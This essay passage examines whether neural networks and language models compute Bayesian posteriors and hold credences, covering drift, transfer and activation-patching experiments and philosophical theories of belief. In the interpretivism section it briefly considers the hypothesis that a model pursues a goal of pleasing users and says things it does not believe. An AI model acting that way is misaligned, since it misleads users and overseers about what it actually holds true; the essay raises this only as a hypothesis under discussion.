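A system could pass every test in the previous section, and so have a good claim to credences, while revising those credences by a method other than Bayes' rule. Its answers might even match a Bayesian's. Such a match is weak evidence of Bayesian computation in a trained network, because training rewards matching answers however the network produces them. Changing the task after training and intervening inside the network provide better evidence.

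### Why training alone produces the match

Suppose a designer trains a network on millions of records of coin tosses. For each record, a program picks a coin with a 0.5 chance of heads, like coin A, or one with a 0.8 chance, like coin B, each half the time. The records don't include which coin was picked, and the network predicts each toss from the earlier ones. The penalty for each prediction, called log loss, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. It is 1 bit if that probability was 0.5 and 2 bits if it was 0.25.

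Now take the records that begin with three heads. As in the first section's example, about 80% of these come from coin B, and the fourth toss lands heads in about 74% of them. If the network gives heads a probability of q at this point, then

average loss = −0.74 × log₂ q − 0.26 × log₂(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is zero when 0.74/q = 0.26/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.74. The average loss there is 0.83 bits, compared with 0.84 at q = 0.8 and 1 at q = 0.5. So the network minimises its average loss by giving the same answer as a Bayesian who knows about the two kinds of coin. The designer doesn't need to build in Bayes' rule, because the training records already contain the frequencies that the rule calculates.

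The same reasoning works for any record and any family of hypotheses. A Bayesian's prediction, called the posterior predictive, is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For any other predictor,

average loss = the Bayesian's average loss + average divergence from the Bayesian's predictions.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two predictors agree. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove this in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* and point out that the proof holds for every architecture.

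In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on prediction and bandit tasks and found that they behaved almost exactly like the best possible Bayesian. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, credit Xie and colleagues (2021) with the first theoretical account of this kind of behaviour in language models. On that account, each document has a hidden topic or style, and a model that predicts the next word well must act as if it were inferring that topic or style.

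But the derivation doesn't depend on how the predictor works. A table of how often heads followed each run of tosses in the training data would also give 0.74 after three heads, and it would contain no hypotheses about coins. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, report very close matches between trained networks and a Bayesian but caution that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." A well-trained network would probably match the Bayesian whether or not it computes like one. The likelihood ratio from the first section is therefore probably close to 1, and the match should barely change anyone's mind about how the network works.

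The derivation also describes only the best possible predictor, and real networks can deviate from it systematically. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained networks on balls drawn from a fixed set of urns. A Bayesian who knew the set would consider only those urns, and the networks' predictions matched this when the set was small. As the set grew, their predictions moved towards those of a Bayesian who considers every possible mix of colours, although that is not the best policy for their training data.

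### Do a model's predictions drift when it reads its own samples?

A stricter test examines how a system's predictions fit together. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses, so that her probability of heads is 8/12. She now invents the next toss, making it heads with that probability, and adds it to the record as if it were real. Her probability then rises to 9/13 if she invented a head and falls to 8/13 if she invented a tail. On average it becomes

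(8/12) × (9/13) + (4/12) × (8/13) = 8/12,

which is where she started. She can invent as many tosses as she likes and her predictions will still not drift on average, because invented tosses contain no information about the coin. A sequence like this, whose expected next value is its current value, is called a martingale.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to in-context learning, where a language model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They showed each model the results of 50 tosses of a coin with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads, let it generate 25 or 100 more, and checked whether its predictions drifted further than would be plausible for a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

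Over 25 tosses, most of the models stayed within the Bayesian's range, though GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, departures were more common. When the data were numbers scattered around an average, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in ordinary language. (All of these models are now several generations old.)

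A second test measured how much the invented continuations differed. A Bayesian's continuations become more alike as the real record grows, because she becomes more certain of the coin's bias. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but was closer to a Bayesian's for GPT-3 and Mistral. Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

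That conclusion seems right about exact Bayesian prediction but less secure about approximate Bayesian prediction. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each toss has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues make the same point, so they rely mainly on short continuations. *Position* (2025) reports that even networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction become slightly too certain over the first few invented samples, after which their predictions stabilise.

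Another reason not to treat the drift test as decisive is that a Bayesian can fail it if she thinks the coin may change. After five heads in a row, the Bayesian from the coin-flip section who expects a new coin 10% of the time gives heads a probability of 0.80 on the next toss. But she gives heads only about 0.60 on the eleventh toss from now, because someone will probably have replaced the coin by then. Her predictions should therefore drift towards 0.5.

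A delta rule, however, can pass the test for drift. If the learner generates its own tosses, with the probability of heads set to its current estimate, the average outcome equals the estimate, so the average correction is zero. But the delta rule is sensitive to the order of the tosses. Starting from 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, it ends at 0.495 after a head and then a tail, but at 0.505 after a tail and then a head. For a coin with a fixed bias, order shouldn't matter, which statisticians call exchangeability. De Finetti proved that anyone whose probabilities for an endless series of tosses don't depend on order must predict like a Bayesian with some prior over the coin's bias. Exchangeability is therefore a much stronger requirement than the absence of drift.

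### How much do the failures cost?

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail the exact tests and ask how much worse the models' predictions are as a result. After 256 random zeros and ones, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had a loss about 0.02 bits per prediction higher than a Bayesian's, and the 14-billion version's was about 0.01 bits higher. Predicting a fair coin at 50% gives a loss of 1 bit per flip, so these differences are small.

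They also compared the models with a simple rival, which sets each symbol's probability equal to its observed frequency. After four heads in four tosses, the rival gives tails a probability of zero, while their Bayesian gives it 10%. With records of four symbols, the smaller model's predictions were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to the rival's. By 256 symbols the difference had vanished, because the Bayesian and the rival then make nearly the same predictions.

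This rules out only a very crude alternative explanation. Chlon and colleagues found no consistent difference between their Bayesian predictor and a rule that adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts. They point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would use this same rule. But a program can add one to each count without considering any hypotheses about the coin, so the comparison can't distinguish Bayesian computation from counting with a small correction. They also averaged the models' predictions over many orderings of the same symbols, which removes much of the sensitivity to order that critics had found.

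An experiment by Chlon and colleagues helps to explain that sensitivity to order. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, receives a number for each token's position. They renumbered the positions in Qwen, without changing its weights or the text, so that every example seemed to occupy the same place. The effect of order fell by a factor of about 21, and the predictions became only slightly worse. Order had no effect on small transformers that they trained without any position numbers. But a network that receives no information about order will automatically pass a test of order, so we learn little from that result about how the network weighs evidence.

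*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) enforces Bayesian behaviour instead of looking for it. Its method needs that behaviour to separate two kinds of uncertainty, so it encourages predictions that don't depend on the order of the data and filters out generated data that a Bayesian would not produce.

### The transfer test

Psychologists faced the same problem in studying the brain. People often combine sight, touch and past experience almost as well as an ideal Bayesian would, and some researchers concluded that the brain performs Bayesian inference. Critics such as Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, objected that one can fit a Bayesian model to almost any behaviour by choosing its prior and other assumptions afterwards. Many defenders replied that their models describe the problem the brain solves, not the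 steps it takes to solve it. On that reading, people are as-if Bayesian, and whether their brains perform Bayesian computations remains open.

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, showed that a process quite unlike Bayesian inference can perform almost perfectly on a familiar task. They proposed testing for Bayesian computation by changing one part of the task. A Bayesian decision combines a prior, a likelihood (how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis), and the payoffs. A system that stores these separately should be able to replace one and keep the others, while a system that has only learned good responses to familiar situations should need more practice after the change.

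Suppose a box holds equal numbers of coins like A and coins like B. Someone draws a coin, tosses it three times and reports three heads. The system then calls the next toss. The experimenter can change the prior by refilling the box so that 90% of the coins are like A, the likelihood by using a reporter who gets each toss wrong 20% of the time, and the payoffs by doubling the prize for correctly calling tails.

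| Situation | Probability of heads next | Best call, equal prizes | Best call, tails pays double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original box, reliable reporter | 0.74 | Heads | Heads |
| 90% of coins like A | 0.59 | Heads | Tails |
| Reporter wrong 20% of the time | 0.71 | Heads | Heads |
| Both changes | 0.57 | Heads | Tails |

The experimenter would teach the system about each change separately, then present a combination it had not seen before. A Bayesian would get the last row right on the first try. With an unreliable reporter, for instance, her posterior for coin B falls to 72% in the original box and to 22% in the refilled one, and she bases her forecast on that. A table of familiar situations would have no entry for the combination.

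Changing the payoffs, like the prize swap in the previous section, tests whether the system keeps its credences separate from its values. Changing the prior or the likelihood tests whether it also keeps these two inputs to Bayes' rule separate from each other. A system could pass the first test and fail the second, and it might then have credences but revise them in some way other than by Bayes' rule.

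Passing this test wouldn't prove Bayesian computation, since a designer could train a network on many combinations until it interpolated between them. As with the prize swap, the evidence is strongest when the combinations are new and the required answers are precise numbers. The language models that reasoned about invented proteins did something similar in writing. It is harder to establish whether networks do anything comparable internally.

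### Small networks with known posteriors

Researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer if they generate all of a network's training data themselves. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on coins with a 0.2 or 0.8 chance of heads and another on coins whose bias could be anything. They then tested both on the first kind of coin. Over 256 predictions, a Bayesian who knew that only two biases were possible should have a total log loss 2.290 bits lower than one who didn't. The first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's.

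They also tested networks in conditions that training had not covered. In one experiment, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of numbers that changed independently. After training, the researchers scrambled which symbol stood for which pair. Feder and Urbanke had calculated in advance that a Bayesian who still relied on the old code would go on losing about 2.24 bits per symbol indefinitely, compared with someone who knew the source. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian program was losing 2.30 bits per symbol and the transformer 2.31.

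This is better evidence than a match on familiar data, because training did not favour a Bayesian's mistakes. But a non-Bayesian program that tracked the two numbers separately would make much the same mistakes. Feder and Urbanke make this point about a related experiment, in which one or both numbers began to follow new patterns partway through. As they had predicted, changing both numbers worsened the network's predictions twice as much as changing one, but the same would be true of any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and in the same way.

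They suggest that a transformer might do this in two steps. Attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones, would collect the relevant counts, and the rest of the network would turn them into a forecast. For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, the network would count k heads in n tosses and output (k + 1) / (n + 2) as the probability of heads on the next toss.

One could call that Bayesian computation, since the two counts determine the whole posterior. But the network might only have learned a curve that links counts to forecasts. The prior would then be built into the curve, and the network would have no separate prior to adjust if someone refilled the box. The posterior also gives probabilities that the curve doesn't. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, for example, a Bayesian is 89% confident that the coin favours heads. The case for Bayesian computation is stronger if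 the network can use its counts to answer several such questions, or can combine them with a different prior.

#### Recovering a posterior from samples

Aswadi and colleagues use a network's own samples to find out which prior and posterior its predictions imply. They trained a transformer on coins with uniformly distributed biases, showed it 5 heads in 32 tosses, and let it continue the record many times. The overall share of heads in each long continuation estimates the coin's bias. The shares formed a distribution very close to the correct posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. When the network started with no tosses, the shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like the prior.

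This method reveals more than a single prediction does, because it recovers the posterior's spread as well as its mean. Aswadi and colleagues take the result to show that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. I am more cautious, because a two-line program that counts k heads in n flips and outputs (k + 1) / (n + 2) would yield the same distribution without storing one. The method recovers the posterior implied by a system's predictions, which the system may not represent internally.

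#### Ruling out memory is not enough

Agarwal and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts by making memorisation impossible. In one task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 billion billion such rules, so no network could store them all. After seeing 17 pairs, a Bayesian gives each of the three remaining outputs a probability of one third. Their transformer's uncertainty differed from the Bayesian's by 0.003 bits on average.

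But a system that hasn't memorised any rules could still get this right by an easy shortcut, without weighing rules. It could cross off each output as it appears and divide the probability equally among the rest.

The result on their other main task is harder to explain without Bayesian computation. The task resembles watching a dealer who secretly switches between five loaded dice. A Bayesian who knows how the dice are loaded and how often the dealer switches keeps a probability for each die, revises it after every roll, and then allows for a switch. Each sequence had new dice and new switching probabilities, which the network read at the start. Its average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 rolls, the length it had trained on, and still only 0.029 bits over 50.

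A modified network shows why the longer sequences matter. Agarwal and colleagues trained a version with no attention in its top two layers. Over 20 rolls its error was 0.0016 bits, so anyone who had tested it only at that length would have called it Bayesian. Over 50 rolls its error was 1.79 bits, out of a possible range of about 2.3. The original and modified networks gave nearly the same answers on familiar sequences but must have reached them differently.

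#### Choosing between kinds of rule

Dalal and colleagues tested whether a small transformer can also infer which kind of rule it has been given. In one task, the rule either adds a fixed amount to a number from 0 to 15, wrapping round after 15, or pairs the 16 numbers arbitrarily. Suppose the network is given 3 → 8 and then 10 → 15. The first pair fits both kinds of rule equally. The second is certain if the rule is "add 5" but has a 1 in 15 chance if the pairing is arbitrary, so the odds become 15 to 1 in favour of addition. A third pair that fits "add 5" makes them 15 × 14 = 210 to 1. The probability implied by the network's predictions was within 0.04 of the correct one on average.

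They then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and supplied a key at the start. A Bayesian who could read the key would be unaffected. But the network's implied probability was now wrong by 0.92 on average, and networks up to 112 times larger were hardly any better. A network trained only to read the key succeeded every time, so reading the key was not the obstacle. A network trained to read the key and then add got 19% of answers right.

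The changing symbols made no difference with another kind of rule. This rule works both ways, so if 3 goes to 9, 9 goes to 3. To detect it, the network only has to check whether a symbol has come up before, which attention does easily. The implied probabilities were within 0.004 of the correct ones for both numbers and symbols.

So these networks don't apply one general procedure to every hypothesis. A defender could reply that the networks weigh hypotheses properly but sometimes can't calculate how well the data fit one of them, like a person who understands Bayes' rule but is bad at arithmetic. We can't tell from the outputs whether this is right. Dalal and colleagues calculated the implied probabilities from the network's predictions and did not look for them inside the network.

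### Belief-state geometry

If a network represents a posterior, we should be able to find it in the network. With two hypotheses, a posterior is a point on a line segment, so 80% confidence in coin B lies four fifths of the way from certainty about A to certainty about B. With three hypotheses, it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. These shapes are called simplexes. New evidence moves the point.

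Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from sources with hidden states, like the dealer's dice, and looked for this shape in the networks' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it reads. According to Aswadi and colleagues, Shai's team trained a linear probe, a simple formula that converts activations into another quantity, to predict the correct posterior over the hidden states. The probe succeeded, so the activations contained the information in the posterior in an easily readable form.

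Agarwal and colleagues found a related pattern in Mamba, a type of network that updates a running summary instead of using attention. When they trained it on the five dice, its final activations formed five clusters, one for each die. But a linear formula using those activations could predict only 40% of the variation in the Bayesian's uncertainty.

Both findings are correlational. A probe shows that information is present in the network's activations, but the network might never use it. Activations also contain a lot of other information about the input, so a probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the posterior. To find out whether the network uses a state, researchers have to change that state and see how the predictions change.

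The simplest intervention is to remove part of the network. In the task with 20 inputs and outputs, Agarwal and colleagues found that removing any one layer of the transformer increased its error more than tenfold, and that one attention head in the first layer was especially important. This is causal evidence that the network's accuracy depends on those parts. But removing part of a lookup table would also make its answers less accurate, so the result doesn't show that the parts hold a posterior.

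Replacing an internal state is more informative than removing it. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) studied small transformers that infer a hidden linear relationship from examples. Their theory predicts that early layers form a rough summary of the relationship, which later layers use to select what information to collect next. When they replaced this summary with one from a different set of examples, the later layers collected different information, as predicted. This is causal evidence that an internal summary guides further inference, although the summary need not be a full posterior.

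Chlon and colleagues made a similar exchange in the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen. They gave it two records with different numbers of ones and zeros and copied a small part of its activity from one run into the other. This restored 85% to 88% of the difference between the two runs' preferences for 1 over 0. Copying random parts of the same size restored none of it. So the model forms some summary of the record and uses it to predict.

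It is less clear what the summary contains. A probe recovered the number of ones and the length of the record together almost perfectly, but this is made easier by the fact that longer records contain more ones. The probe explained 90% of the variation in the share of ones alone. Exchanging a running average would also have changed the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model stores how much evidence it has.

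An experimenter could test this with the previous section's records of 2 heads in 4 tosses and 200 heads in 400, by copying the summary of one record into a run on the other and then adding several new heads. If the prediction moved less after the summary of 400 tosses than after the summary of 4, the summary would contain more than an average. Repeating the test with a change of prior would also help.

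### Do the results carry over to large language models?

The small networks (up to 26 million parameters in Feder and Urbanke's work) learned one family of problems from data that fitted it perfectly. Text from the internet doesn't fit a single family so neatly. Feder and Urbanke point out that without a stable family of sources behind the training data, there is no single Bayesian for the network to imitate. Agarwal and colleagues hope to find the same geometry in large models but describe this as an open question, and Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether their sampling method works for large models.

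Dalal and colleagues gave several language models the task with rules that work both ways. All of these models now have stronger successors. The table shows how far the tested models' implied probability for the kind of rule and their uncertainty about the next answer were from a Bayesian's.

| Model | Error in probability of the rule type | Error in uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on the task | 0.004 | 0.011 |
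| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The models usually became more certain as evidence accumulated, and their implied probabilities moved in the right direction. Of the language models, Claude did worst on certainty but came closest to a Bayesian on implied probabilities, so matching only a Bayesian's overall uncertainty can be misleading.

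The measured gap between the language models and the small transformer probably overstates the real difference. Dalal and colleagues had to estimate some models' probabilities from 20 samples, and for others they could see only the five most likely tokens. More importantly, the language models were told in the prompt that the rule paired the numbers without repeats, but not that half of all rules worked both ways, which the small transformer had learned from training. A Bayesian who read the same prompt and thought such rules were rare would also have disagreed with the reference answers.

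When Dalal and colleagues asked three of the models to reason step by step, the models chose the right number 6% to 9% of the time, about as often as chance. GPT-4o was right 21% of the time when it answered immediately. Written reasoning had made language models much more Bayesian in the coin and protein tasks, but the prompts for those tasks supplied the hypotheses. In this task, the models had to think of the right hypothesis themselves, and it never appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning. Dalal and colleagues used only one prompt for this comparison, and it needs repeating with current models.

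Swapping activity in Qwen provides the most direct evidence from inside a general language model. The result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' suggestion that models keep no count of coin flips unless they write one down. The two could be compatible if the model computes a summary from the text each time it makes a prediction.

### Teaching a language model to imitate a Bayesian

Language models that don't update like a Bayesian can be trained to, as Qiu and colleagues (2026) did in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A simulated user had fixed preferences about flights, such as how much price mattered compared with the number of stops. In each of several rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. A Bayesian program played the assistant by keeping a probability for each possible set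 of preferences and revising it after every round.

Untrained language models improved little after the first round. Qiu and colleagues then trained some of them to copy the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. These models improved more than models trained on the correct answers. This makes sense, because the program's guesses are reasonable given the evidence so far, whereas the correct answers depend on user preferences that the assistant can't yet know.

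The improvement on flights is what we would expect from the log-loss argument, since the training rewarded agreement with a Bayesian. More interestingly, the improvement carried over to recommending hotels and products in an online shop, which the training had not included. A table of responses to particular flights couldn't have produced that, so the models must have learned something more general about inferring preferences from choices.

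The method that transferred between these tasks need not have been Bayes' rule. In all of them, a user with stable tastes chooses repeatedly from a short list, and the assistant has to work out which features matter to the user. A simpler method would transfer equally well, such as giving more weight to the features on which the chosen option was better, with a smaller increase each round. Such a method has no prior over preferences and assigns no probabilities to competing hypotheses.

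Maloney and Mamassian's test could help separate the two explanations. An experimenter could tell the trained model that nine users in ten care mostly about price, or that this user clicks on the wrong flight one time in five, and then tell it both. A Bayesian would rely less on each choice by an unreliable user and more on what is known about other users, by amounts we can calculate. If the model's recommendations shifted by about the same amounts without further training or written calculation, the simpler method would no longer explain them.

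## On which theories of belief would such a system have credences?

A hypothetical language model is given the results of 100 coin tosses, 80 of them heads. It puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 79%, as a Bayesian with a uniform prior would. It buys tickets on heads when they are cheap and declines them when they are expensive. As more results come in, its estimates stay within a few percentage points of the Bayesian's. Nobody has looked inside it or tested it beyond simple coin bets.

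Whether this betting model has a credence of about 0.79 in heads depends partly on facts nobody has checked and partly on what a credence is.

### How much behaviour does interpretivism need?

Interpretivists attribute to the model whichever combination of credences and desires best makes sense of its behaviour as a whole. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. So on this view the betting model can't have a credence in heads unless it also wants something, such as points.

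A very strict interpretivist would require preferences that obey every axiom of decision theory. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein considers this too strong, since people's preferences may break the axioms too. Goldstein imagines an organism that maximises expected utility in 95% of its decisions and chooses at random in the rest. There is no better theory of its behaviour, so an interpretivist can say that it has the credences and utilities it usually acts on.

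The number of bets therefore matters less than whether a rival theory explains them equally well. A thousand more bets on the same coin wouldn't help, because a delta rule would explain those too. A few dozen choices might be enough if they included swapped prizes, a report that someone had replaced the coin, and tickets on several tosses at once. The same credence should also fit what the model does outside betting, for example when a user asks whether to rely on the coin landing heads. Smolin and Wilder found that one number predicts a strong model's answers to many different requests, which is the right kind of evidence.

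Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system could have beliefs and desires even if it only produced text, since a person who could act only through text would still have both. They also point to coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But these agents take their goals from a user's prompt, start each session without memories, and respond to a patchwork of influences from training and instructions. Taking goals from a user seems the least serious of these problems, since a broker who bets a client's money also has goals that someone else set.

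Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. A slight change of wording can change what a model does, as it often did in the coin experiments. They suggest two possible replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The other is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

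The second reply is hard to test, because it could explain away almost any inconsistency. The first seems to leave an interpretivist with very little behaviour for each agent, but an experimenter can collect more in a way that is impossible with a person, by saving the conversation after the 100th toss and continuing it in hundreds of different ways, asking for a bet in one copy and a forecast in another. If one credence predicted the model's behaviour in nearly all the copies, an interpretivist would have good reason to attribute it to the model, at least for the length of that conversation.

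### From representing the coin to believing something about it

Representationalists require an inner state that has the right content, such as that the coin will land heads, and that guides action. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions on representation from the philosophical literature and argue that language models meet them all. For the betting model, the conditions would be roughly these:

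- The state carries information about the coin.
- The state makes a difference to what the model does.
- The model reasons with it much as people reason with their beliefs.
- The states have the same structure as what they represent, so that the state for a 70% coin lies between those for a 60% coin and an 80% coin.
- Training selected the state because it carried this information.

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited those activations, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite the networks that Shai's team trained on sources with hidden states, and say the activations in effect encode the networks' credences about those states.

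That description needs some qualification, because a system can represent something without believing it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with the example of someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. Imagining this is not defective if it is false, but a false belief is defective just because it is false. Pretraining doesn't make a model's states subject to this standard, since their function is to help predict text. If people write "heads" more often than coins land heads, a state that exaggerated the chance of heads could serve that function perfectly.

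Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generally lack beliefs. A model's states could get the aim of being true from training that rewards truthful answers, from perception, or from training text that someone chose for its truth. Whether the betting model has credences would then depend on its history as well as on how it works now. Oddly, two models with the same weights could differ in whether they have credences, if just one of them had reached those weights through training for truth. The last of the five conditions above has a similar consequence for representation.

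Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for belief and desire. They therefore do not attribute beliefs to models. They expect representationalists to answer the open question more easily than interpretivists, because researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model.

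### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also recommend examining a model's internal states. They doubt that bets can reveal what a language model believes, since it can't receive the winnings and might not care about them if it could. They propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

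Accuracy means that what researchers read from the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. The betting model's answers are accurate, so its inner state is probably accurate too. But a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", but only 40% to 60% accurate on data that included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe for coins could fail similarly if it had only learned to respond to the word "heads", so researchers should also test it on tosses that the prompt describes as "not tails".

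We can learn little about coherence from good bets on single tosses. The model's credences in heads and tails should add up to about 1, and rewording a proposition shouldn't change its credence. The same method of reading the state should work for combinations, such as heads on the next toss and tails on the one after. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, because people don't have it either.

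To meet the uniformity condition, the model must encode its confidence in the same way across subjects, so that a probe that works for coins also works for capital cities. The coin bets are no evidence either way. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity in language models, which seem to encode truth differently for affirmative and negated statements about cities. But they describe the condition as pragmatic and grant that a model would still have beliefs in some sense if it tracked the truth in different ways for different subjects. Failing this condition seems less damaging than failing the others, since a gambler who had opinions only about coins would still have credences about coins.

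The most important condition for this case is use, which requires the model to draw on the state when choosing its output, as a person draws on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If researchers altered the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they encoded falsity, the model might recommend the newspaper. With the betting model, researchers could lower the internal estimate of the chance of heads from 0.8 to 0.3 and see whether the model starts betting on tails and predicts about 15 heads in the next 50 tosses. Chlon and colleagues did something similar when they exchanged activity between two runs of Qwen, but they tested only the model's prediction of the next symbol.

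None of the four conditions concerns how credences change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires any particular kind of updating. On their account, the betting model's resemblance to a Bayesian is almost irrelevant to whether it has credences. The case for its having credences would be just as good if it updated by a delta rule, provided the resulting state met the conditions.

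The philosopher Grace Helton, whose argument Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, sets a weaker requirement. Helton holds that a believer must be able to change a belief in response to strong evidence against it. The betting model can do this within a conversation, even though its weights stay the same.

### Do researchers mean it literally?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do have credences, they argue, current methods of measurement may not track them.

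In support of the first claim, Keeling and Street note that researchers run experiments to find out how confident a model is, which suggests that these researchers think there is a fact to discover. Keeling and Street also reject two other readings of talk about a model's confidence. Such talk can't just be shorthand for the model's next-token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in propositions that aren't about tokens. It also can't just refer to useful numbers extracted from a model, because many of these researchers want models to be honest and worry that a model could produce accurate probabilities by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the researchers distinguish those probabilities from the model's own confidence.

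Some researchers use "belief" more loosely. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical blog post from January 2026, Jessica imagines a talk about medical decisions by language models. When the audience objects to the word "beliefs", the speaker switches to "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors". In the comments, Jessica explains that decision theorists conventionally call the probabilities they elicit from an agent its "belief distribution", and that nobody seems to mind when the agent is idealised. One commenter replied that the word can lead people to think of a language model as a person. Jessica doesn't want to use the word casually either, but finds the alternatives messy too.

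"Belief" is a useful modelling term for studying whether a model's reported probabilities predict its decisions. In this sense, the betting model has a 79% belief in heads, and so does a spreadsheet that prints "79%" and a recommended bet. Keeling and Street allow that some researchers may not intend their attributions literally. The debate about what credences are hardly matters for such researchers, but their results don't show that the betting model has a credence.

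### What the usual measurements could miss

For their second claim, Keeling and Street consider whether credences are the best explanation of what language models can do. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But a probe could also do this if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees. An internal label meaning "probably heads" would explain why the betting model favours heads, but not why it pays different prices for bets on coins with different records.

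The most obvious way to measure the model's credence is to ask for it, but the software picks each answer at random from several possible ones, so the answer might be 79% on one occasion and 74% on another. Repeating the question many times helps, but the results then depend on settings that the user controls, such as the temperature, as explained in the first section, and the sampling method.

Suppose the model, asked whether the coin will land heads, gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. Top-p sampling, a common method, chooses only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, that set contains only "yes", so the model answers "yes" every time. If the threshold is 0.9 and the model's weights are unchanged, the set contains both words, and the model answers "yes" 60% of the time.

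Keeling and Street suggest avoiding these distortions by setting the temperature and the top-p threshold to 1, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them. Even then, they know of no good reason to think that the frequency of an answer matches the strength of a belief. A person with a credence of 0.79 in heads, asked 100 times whether the coin will land heads, would probably say yes all 100 times.

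### Credences from "yes" and "no"

Hofweber and colleagues propose deriving credences from token probabilities without sampling. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and divide the probability of assent by the total probability of assent and dissent. This is essentially one of the rules from the first section that Keeling and Street reject.

If the betting model gives a probability of 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent, 0.15 to hedges such as "probably" and 0.10 to irrelevant replies, its credence in heads is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8.

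The rule avoids several of Keeling and Street's worries. It excludes irrelevant replies, and the choice of sampling method doesn't affect the result. Temperature still affects it, so the rule needs a fixed temperature.

Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged answers. They want to check whether a model that says "I am certain" really has a high credence, and letting such phrases help determine the credence would blur this comparison. That is a fair reason, but the results can be strange. On their measure, a model that gave "yes" 0.08, "no" 0.02 and "I'm not sure" 0.90 would also have a credence of 0.8.

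Rewording the question is also a problem, because it can change the probabilities. If a model's credences in heads and tails don't add up to 1, Hofweber and colleagues can treat that as irrational, since their definition doesn't require them to. But if two wordings of the same question yield different numbers, it is unclear which number is the model's credence in the proposition.

The rule is also in tension with their view that a model can acquire beliefs through training that rewards truthful answers. As the first section explained, reward training may push the probability of the best answer close to 1. Under the rule, the betting model would then have a credence close to 1 in heads, even though it prices its tickets as if heads had a 79% chance. In this case, the prices seem a better guide to its credence.

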